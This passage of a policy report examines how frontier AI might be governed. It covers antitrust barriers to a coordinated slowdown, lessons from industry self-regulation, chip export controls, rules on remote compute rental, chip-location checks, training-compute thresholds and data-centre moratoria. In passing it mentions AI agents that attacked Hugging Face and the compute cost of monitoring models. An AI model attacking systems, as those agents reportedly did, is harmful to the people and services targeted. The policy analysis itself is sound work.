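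In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver.

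OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He and Amodei may both be right, because some kinds of cooperation are much safer legally than others. Since 2014, federal policy has allowed companies to exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not necessarily for agreements on release dates or the pace of development. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had issued no replacement by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. New guidelines would reassure companies but wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

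Some antitrust specialists think the obstacle is smaller. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Competition law can also protect a race to the top. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required. AI companies that agreed not to exceed a modest safety standard might face a similar case.

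Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at stated capability thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he also thinks it is the least likely in the near term. The companies say that slowing down together is one of the most valuable things they could do, but they may be unable to do it without the government.

### Chemicals, nuclear power and aircraft

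Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to show results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a code of conduct on pollution, plant safety and openness towards neighbours, and made it a condition of membership.

The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories have to report to the government. The members improved more slowly than the non-members. At the time, the association did not require outside inspections and had no real sanction for members who fell short, so a company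 could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much of the work. The comparison can't show what the members would have done without Responsible Care, but it provides no evidence that signing the code made them cleaner. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account of why it worked. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives see the grades at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing because their peers understand what it means. The industry's insurer also considers INPO's judgement. Federal law requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the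 plant's own insurance covers. Operators also knew that a second serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country.

Peer pressure had limits even in the US nuclear power industry. For years the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were at fault, and the company's top executives left. INPO's criticism had force because the commission could shut plants down. Emergency shutdowns of reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so the decline can't all be credited to INPO.

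The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its work to companies, authorising Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft designs meet the rules. These employees know the aircraft better than government officials do, but Boeing pays them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that depended on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about this software from the FAA while under pressure to catch up with a competing Airbus model. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees who did the FAA's checks said they had felt undue pressure.

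The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became far safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. But the crashes do count against Zuckerberg's argument. Boeing had a strong commercial incentive to build a safe aircraft, since the crashes cost it more than $20 billion, yet that incentive didn't overcome the pressure of a deadline.

### Security rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, compared American security regimes in areas such as electricity, health care, payment cards and defence contracting. The electricity industry is the closest parallel to the AI companies' situation. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, utilities created a body to set voluntary standards. It couldn't enforce them, and some utilities didn't fully comply, even though one careless utility can endanger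 the whole grid. The body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

Companies that assessed themselves often did badly when someone checked. The Department of Defense let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until auditors examined a sample in 2019 and found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Health regulators found similar failures when they began auditing hospitals and other holders of patient records instead of relying on self-assessments. These cases matter when a developer reports that it has met its own security standard, because the contractors and hospitals fell short even though they had legal duties.

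Government regimes also had failures. The number of staff investigating breaches of health-data rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the plants' security rules expired in 2023. Mitch and colleagues still rate a government-enforced regime highest for security and compliance in AI and self-regulation lowest on both, though they rate the government-enforced regime most costly to industry. These ratings are judgements, because there was too little public data on actual security to determine which regimes protect best.

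### How far the lessons apply to AI

| Industry | Closest resemblance to AI | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Companies wrote their own promises during public alarm | Plants must report their emissions, while AI risk has no comparable measure |
| Nuclear power | One company's accident can bring restrictions on all | Most utilities were local monopolies, so helping another plant lost them no customers |
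| Aircraft | Employees judge their own company's product while a rival pulls ahead | A new design needs a government certificate, and its examiners can draw on decades of accidents |
| Data and grid security | Developers must also protect model weights from theft | Auditors can look for known safeguards, but no checklist rules out loss of control |

The more successful arrangements had inspectors who understood the work, members who suffered from each other's failures, and an authority that could step in when persuasion failed. AI companies have only some of these features. Embedded evaluators could resemble INPO's inspectors, but Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it. He expects voluntary evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company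 collapsed. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them do, he writes, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they examine. Nuclear inspectors from other operators also return to the industry, but their employers would share the cost of an accident caused by a problem they had overlooked.

AI developers have no comparable arrangement for sharing the cost of an accident. They share a reputation to some extent, since the attack on Hugging Face brought political attention to all of them. However, a developer can also gain customers from a competitor's incident, which hardly ever happened to a nuclear utility. A common insurance fund would make each developer care more about the others' safeguards, but it would require a reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody has.

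Pressure can also come from companies that control something others need, as with payment cards. The card companies' security standard binds shops through private contracts, and a shop that ignores it can lose the ability to take cards, which almost every shop needs. Enforcement is imperfect, and Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so insecure businesses received certificates. In AI, the closest equivalent is computing power, but its largest suppliers would have a conflict of interest as enforcers. Aicentral points out that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon holds a valuable stake in Anthropic, so each would lose money by cutting off the developer it has invested in if that developer raced.

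## How can governments control AI through computing power?

A government can restrict the supply of computing power by law, without relying on suppliers that have invested in AI developers. Chips are easier to control than software because someone has to manufacture, ship, install and power them, whereas anyone can copy a program in minutes. Officials can also count chips and look up each type's speed. Few companies make the most advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips on the open market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the vast majority of Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. A frontier developer also needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips,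 which are hard to buy or house in secret.

Governments can use computing power in three ways:

- They can decide whom a law covers by setting a compute threshold, such as California's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training computation. The threshold itself doesn't limit anyone's computing power.
- They can deny chips to rivals through export controls.
- They can monitor or cap training, for example by requiring data centres to report large training runs or by forbidding runs above a certain size. No government is known to have set such a cap.

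### How to calculate training computation

A developer can estimate the computation needed before training starts. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. The total in FLOP is therefore about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens.

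Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, close to the scale of the largest model Meta released in 2024, takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, but below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The same model would reach California's threshold if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

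A model's total number of parameters doesn't determine its training compute, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need only 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. California also counts later training, including reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under its threshold by splitting training into stages.

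An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In training, a chip might average 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. A cluster of 200,000 such chips delivers 200,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second, and reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. A regulator that relied on quarterly reports could learn of such a run only after it had finished. It would do better to require advance notice, which is possible because the developer knows the run's planned size.

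### Licences for sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, which was one generation behind the company's best chips at the time. Approved Chinese customers could buy it if each chip passed through the United States for inspection and the government collected 25%, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials had apparently concluded that a complete ban was pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. The arrangement gives the government a financial interest in sales it may later want to stop.

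Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December and May, and the department approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals covered the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. They included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

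Few of these chips seem to have reached China. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told a House committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). Licensing records list several of the largest orders as not shipped (Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026)). Nobody has published the total number shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. American licences may not have been the only obstacle, because Chinese regulators were considering import limits of their own to protect domestic chipmakers.

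The approvals still matter because the chips would have provided a lot of computing power if delivered. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so Alibaba's 75,000 chips could have reached 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 39 days.

### Megaspeed

Chinese companies can also get computing power through other countries, either by smuggling chips into China or by renting chips that stay abroad. The American government suspects Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of smuggling. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba. Prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation but have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

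The American inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, according to Raj, in *Explained*. Seventeen months after that, on 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that need a licence for controlled American technology. Weeks earlier, the press had reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. In its filing, the department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would divert chips to unauthorised users (Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*).

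Nvidia acted long before the government did in this case, but only after officials had asked for its records, and by then it had sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Lau and colleagues describe the New York Times's finding that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

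Specialists disagree about how much difference Megaspeed's listing makes. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says it will have almost no effect on chips made in Taiwan, because the department left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware replies that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that the listing helps because officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default.

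### Rented computing power

Renting chips to Chinese companies was harder to stop than smuggling. Since 2023, American rules had forbidden exporting advanced chips to other countries for a Chinese company, but they did not expressly cover renting out computing time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

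On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by remotely using chips in foreign data centres (BIS (2026)). The rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800. National Law Review's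 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or H200s exceed the limit, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

The rule requires the seller to collect information about whom the data centre serves and who owns those clients. If the data centre refuses to answer, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a Chinese company can't avoid it simply by spreading a training run across several small sites. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also covers computing power used to train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

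National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two further changes: exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, and it is harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. American companies' data centres in those five countries are exempt from the licence requirement, but suppliers must report the product, quantity and destination every month. These reports should give officials a much better count of the chips there.

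It had some effect almost immediately. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, and Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*).

The rule's main gap is that it does not by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the bureau thought it needed a new law. The bureau now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited some rentals, which could expose companies to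 penalties for deals they believed were legal.

### The defence bill

Congress may write some of these controls into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained three chip measures in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve them, agreed to include them in the final package (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both chambers still had to vote on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

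| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one ahead of the H200, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by companies in allied countries |

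Eastland describes the ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would make it permanent. Even a temporary statutory ban would be harder to reverse than the current rules. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip controls in January 2025, the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce them, and the November 2026 rule repealed them. Trump opened the H200 trade without a vote in Congress. Nvidia also influences legislation, and in 2025 its lobbying helped remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

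These measures restrict Chinese developers but not American ones, so they reduce catastrophic risk only if slowing China makes the world safer. One argument for them is that an American lead allows more time for caution. But a promise like Anthropic's, to delay some models if it has a clear lead, depends on its lead over all its competitors, and chip controls don't affect its lead over OpenAI, Google or Meta. The opposing argument is that a country cut off from American chips will build its own, and the United States will then have no control over where those chips go. Huawei had already made significant progress since the first bans, although its chips were still slower than Nvidia's.

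### How to check where a chip is

The Chip Security Act depends on officials being able to locate chips after they are sold. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. A trusted server at a known location later sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server.

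Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to a distance of at most about 100 kilometres. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away. Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer without obtaining the chip's cryptographic key.

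A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can cause the same delay as a long distance. A chip that doesn't reply could be in China, broken or switched off. The method also can't show who is using the chip or for what. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia while Alibaba rented them, a location check would have found them all where they were supposed to be. The rule on rented computing power addresses this problem but relies on paperwork from data centres, so each measure covers a weakness in the other.

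An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track chips for American government audits. The technical objection is now much weaker, though smugglers have a strong incentive to keep stolen chips off a network that would report them.

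### Monitoring or capping a training run

Inspectors can also count chips to work out the most training their owner could do. At 40% of its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year. An owner with fewer than about 7,900 H100s can't reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year at that rate, whatever software the chips run.

Counting chips is much less useful for enforcing a cap on the leading American developers, which have far more chips than that and use many of them to serve customers. An inspector would have to know what the chips are doing. During pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, while chips that serve customers work in small, separate groups. Network traffic and electricity use can help an inspector distinguish the two. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model generates large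 amounts of text in both.

A cloud company could report how many chips a developer rents and for how long. Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, so the state would need on-site inspectors or monitoring equipment that the companies can't tamper with. The tools that "Pacing the Frontier" calls for would probably have to include reliable monitoring of this kind.

### When training gets cheaper

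Critics of compute thresholds point out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Suppose efficiency triples each year, as in the example Anthropic uses in its safety policy. After three years, an ability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below even the European threshold.

The table gives the time each group of chips would need, again assuming each chip runs at 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. The first row is just under the new American limit on rented computing power.

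| Chips | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 142 days | Just over a year | 10.5 years |
| 75,000 H200s, as approved for Alibaba | 1.4 days | 3.9 days | 39 days |
| 200,000 H100s | 13 hours | 1.4 days | 14.5 days |

A Chinese company that rents 757 chips today has no realistic chance of training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the limit stayed at 757 chips for three years and training efficiency kept tripling each year, the company could then train an equally capable model in under five months.

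Governments can change these thresholds. The European Commission can amend its own without a new act of parliament, and from 2027 California's technology department must recommend updates to its definitions every year. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as developers use more computation, while one meant to catch any model that could help make a biological weapon has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A single number therefore can't serve both purposes for long. With computation and efficiency both tripling each year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to rise to 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> after three years for the first purpose and fall to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the second, a 729-fold difference.

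Some laws could use a test of dangerous ability, rather than the amount of computation, as the trigger for their requirements, as company frameworks do. Such a test measures the danger more directly, but the result comes only after at least part of the training, and someone must first decide which models to test. Computation is useful for that decision because developers know the figure in advance and have little room to dispute it. A sensible combination would use computation to decide which developers must test and the test results to decide what they must do. It would still miss small, specialised models unless officials could also designate them individually, as the European AI Office can.

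Better algorithms weaken export controls less, because American developers benefit from them too. A country limited to a tenth of its rival's computing power still has a tenth after everyone's training needs only a third as much computing power. But the country will eventually reach any given ability, so chip controls of this kind can delay a dangerous ability but can't prevent it. If efficiency triples each year, a country with a tenth of the computing power can match what its rival can do now in about two years (3<sup>2.1</sup> ≈ 10).

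### Running and copying a model

Thresholds based on training also don't count the computation used to run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it is given more time to work, and its owner can run many copies at once. Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> for the 400-billion-parameter model. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating tokens than in training, perhaps at 10% of their maximum speed. At that rate, the cluster of 200,000 chips would produce 25 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second. A law that counts only training would apply the same rules to this owner as to someone who runs a single copy.

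Chip controls deal with large numbers of AI agents better than training thresholds do, because running half a million agents also takes hardware. The American limit on rented computing power already counts the capacity a company can use, whether for training or for running models.

Copies of a trained model are harder to control through computing power. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on one portable drive. Once a developer has published them or a thief has stolen them, people can use the model without repeating the training. The January 2025 export rule required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more (Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025)), but the November 2026 rule repealed that control along with the rest. Controls on chips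 can still stop a thief from running copies on a large scale, but they can't stop a small group from running one copy, because eight H200s have enough memory for the whole model and the American limit on rentals begins at 758.

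## Can energy and data-centre rules reduce AI risk?

Chips need electricity, cooling and a building, so a government can also limit computing power through its control of the grid and land. These powers are much older than AI, and most belong to utility regulators, environmental agencies and town councils. In 2026 American authorities used them against data centres on a large scale, though rarely out of concern about what AI models might do.

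### From megawatts to chips

A cluster of 200,000 H100-generation chips needs about 300 megawatts (MW), roughly the average consumption of 250,000 American homes. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, of which the chip itself uses at most 0.7 kilowatts and cooling and surrounding equipment use the rest. One gigawatt (1,000 MW) therefore supports about 670,000 such chips.

The table applies this figure to some of the size limits that legislators and voters chose in 2026. It again assumes that each chip averages 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second.

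| Power | Example | Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | A size limit in the federal moratorium bill | 13,300 | 217 days |
| 25 MW | Common cap in Midwestern ballot measures | 16,700 | 174 days |
| 50 MW | Limit in New York's pause | 33,300 | 87 days |
| 300 MW | The cluster described above | 200,000 | 14.5 days |
| 1,000 MW | One gigawatt | 667,000 | 4.3 days |

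A town that caps data centres at 25 MW keeps out the largest ones. But a developer could still train a model to California's compute threshold in under six months in a data centre that complies with the cap. More efficient chips also weaken a cap. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.3 times as much computation as an H100 and draws about 1.4 times the power, so it does about 1.6 times as much computation with the same electricity.

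### Where officials can act

A data-centre developer first needs land with the right zoning, construction permits, and air-pollution permits for any generators. A town council or an environmental agency can therefore stop a project before construction begins. Most data centres also need a grid connection. In Texas, applicants must prove that they control a site and must pay for most of the grid upgrades they need (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Electricity tariffs and tax rules affect what a data centre costs to build and run. A moratorium temporarily suspends permits or grid connections, usually for all projects above a certain size.

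The same Texas law makes large new users accept that the grid operator may cut off their power in an emergency. This curtailment can stop a data centre that is already running, but it is meant for electricity shortages and would be a poor way to stop a dangerous model. Data centres usually have backup generators, and copies of the model elsewhere would keep running.

### The measures of 2026

| Measure | Status | Stated motive |
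|---|---|---|
| Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act, announced 25 March | Pending | Safety of humanity, jobs, electricity bills, environment |
| New York order, 14 July | In force for up to a year; no state environmental permits for data centres above 50 MW | Electricity bills, water, noise |
| Texas directive, 3 August | Grid approvals paused for an audit due on 10 December | Grid reliability, bills, water, neighbours |
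| Local ballot measures, 3 November | Voters supported new limits in 40 of 41, by one count | Power demand, land use, a say in approvals |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) | Passed the Senate on 19 November and went to the House | Faster energy projects; data centres pay their own costs |
| Canadian agreement with AI companies | Voluntary | Noise, pollution, water, electricity |

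In his directive on the Texas pause, Abbott (2026), then governor, wrote about the grid, water, tax breaks and noise, but did not mention the risks of AI models. He cited requests to connect 474 gigawatts to the grid, more than five times its record peak demand. About 90% came from data centres. That would be enough electricity for some 280 million chips, over 300 times as many as American officials approved for sale to China. Kern reports that the state's chief utility regulator expects much of this demand never to materialise.

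The pause had large exceptions from the start. It exempted data centres that were already approved and under construction, had their own power supply, or were in parts of Texas outside the main grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). In September, Abbott also asked the environmental agency to stop issuing permits. The agency resumed issuing them in mid-November, before the grid operator, ERCOT, had reported its findings, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion project by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Abbott had lost re-election by then, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

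ERCOT's audit also offers a clear comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Some data centres had ignored an earlier survey of their water and power use, although state law required them to answer. When Abbott threatened to deny them a grid connection, 95% of projects answered a longer survey. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six projects had indicated that they were open to this by 3 December. Some developers were worried about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT offered to name only the county. Even so, these responses suggest that companies are much more likely to comply with a duty when they stand to lose something they need.

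The table's count of ballot measures comes from National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and other trackers counted up to 47. Some measures ban data centres outright, while others cap their size or pause approvals for 180 days. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A campaigner in Florida told Capital B that people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026).

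BAAJA would make data centres pay for the power plants and lines that serve them. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) reports that the requirement applies above 20 MW, but Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy, Nearly Half Of Senate Democrats Join* (2026) describes a late rewrite that covers data centres of all sizes. The bill would also limit federal environmental reviews to two years and cut the time for filing most lawsuits against them from six years to 150 days. Popular Information's *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises* reports that the bill's critics expect more data centres as a result. If they are right, the bill could increase the total supply of computing power even while making data centres pay more.

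After public opposition to data centres, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies to limit noise and pollution and to work with communities on water and electricity, according to Global News. An American industry group made a similar pledge after the November votes, but neither commitment covers what companies do with their chips.

### Who wants to use energy against catastrophic risk?

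The federal moratorium bill is the only measure in the table that was written partly to limit catastrophic risk. New York dealt with data centres and AI safety separately. Governor Kathy Hochul paused large data centres and, on the same day, announced an office that would give frontier developers a way to report safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026).

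Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the moratorium bill, which they describe as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites two of the open letters on AI risk and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release and protect workers, electricity customers and the environment.

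The moratorium would therefore work partly as a bargaining tool. Companies that wanted to build would have a strong reason to support a safety law, because the freeze would continue without one. But they could also spend their money on getting the freeze repealed, although money doesn't guarantee success on this issue. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 in the November ballot votes. The companies and their allies lost nearly all of those votes.

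WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber when its sponsors announced it in March. Democrats have since won both chambers, but not the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Some politicians now combine opposition to data centres with concern about AI itself. In September, Sanders also introduced a bill that targets superintelligence directly, which Crowell & Moring list among the proposals for the new Congress. They also mention William Lawrence, a newly elected Michigan Democrat who campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

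### What a freeze would do to the risk

In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, computing power and efficiency each triple every year, for a ninefold gain. If a worldwide freeze held computing power constant while efficiency kept tripling, development would move at half the pace, because the same ninefold gain would take two years.

The real effect could be larger, because researchers need computing power to test ideas for better algorithms. It could also be smaller, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training models, or replace old chips with faster ones where upgrades are allowed. No single country could impose a worldwide freeze. The moratorium bill tries to stop construction from moving abroad by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. New York's pause has no such protection, and the largest data centres weren't going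 there anyway, according to the Associated Press's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026).

A freeze on new data centres also acts slowly. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion Amazon project by banning data centres above 25 MW, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Amazon hadn't planned to start building until 2028, so the vote only removes computing power that would have become available after that. By contrast, OpenAI began releasing Astra less than a month after first warning about it. New limits on construction don't affect models that developers have already trained, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on existing hardware. State law also often protects projects that are already approved.

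Even a successful limit reduces how much computing power companies have without making them use it more safely. If monitoring takes a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, as OpenAI's did in August, a company with a fixed number of chips must use about a sixth of them for monitoring. When chips are scarce, the company gives up more sales and research by doing this, so a shortage could tempt it to monitor less. A shortage could also slow the training of a dangerous model, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

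Limits on construction also favour companies that already have large data centres. National Law Review predicts that existing sites will face less competition and that their owners may charge higher rents. Having fewer new AI developers might reduce the pressure to race, but the leading companies, whose models are closest to having dangerous abilities, would keep most of their advantage.

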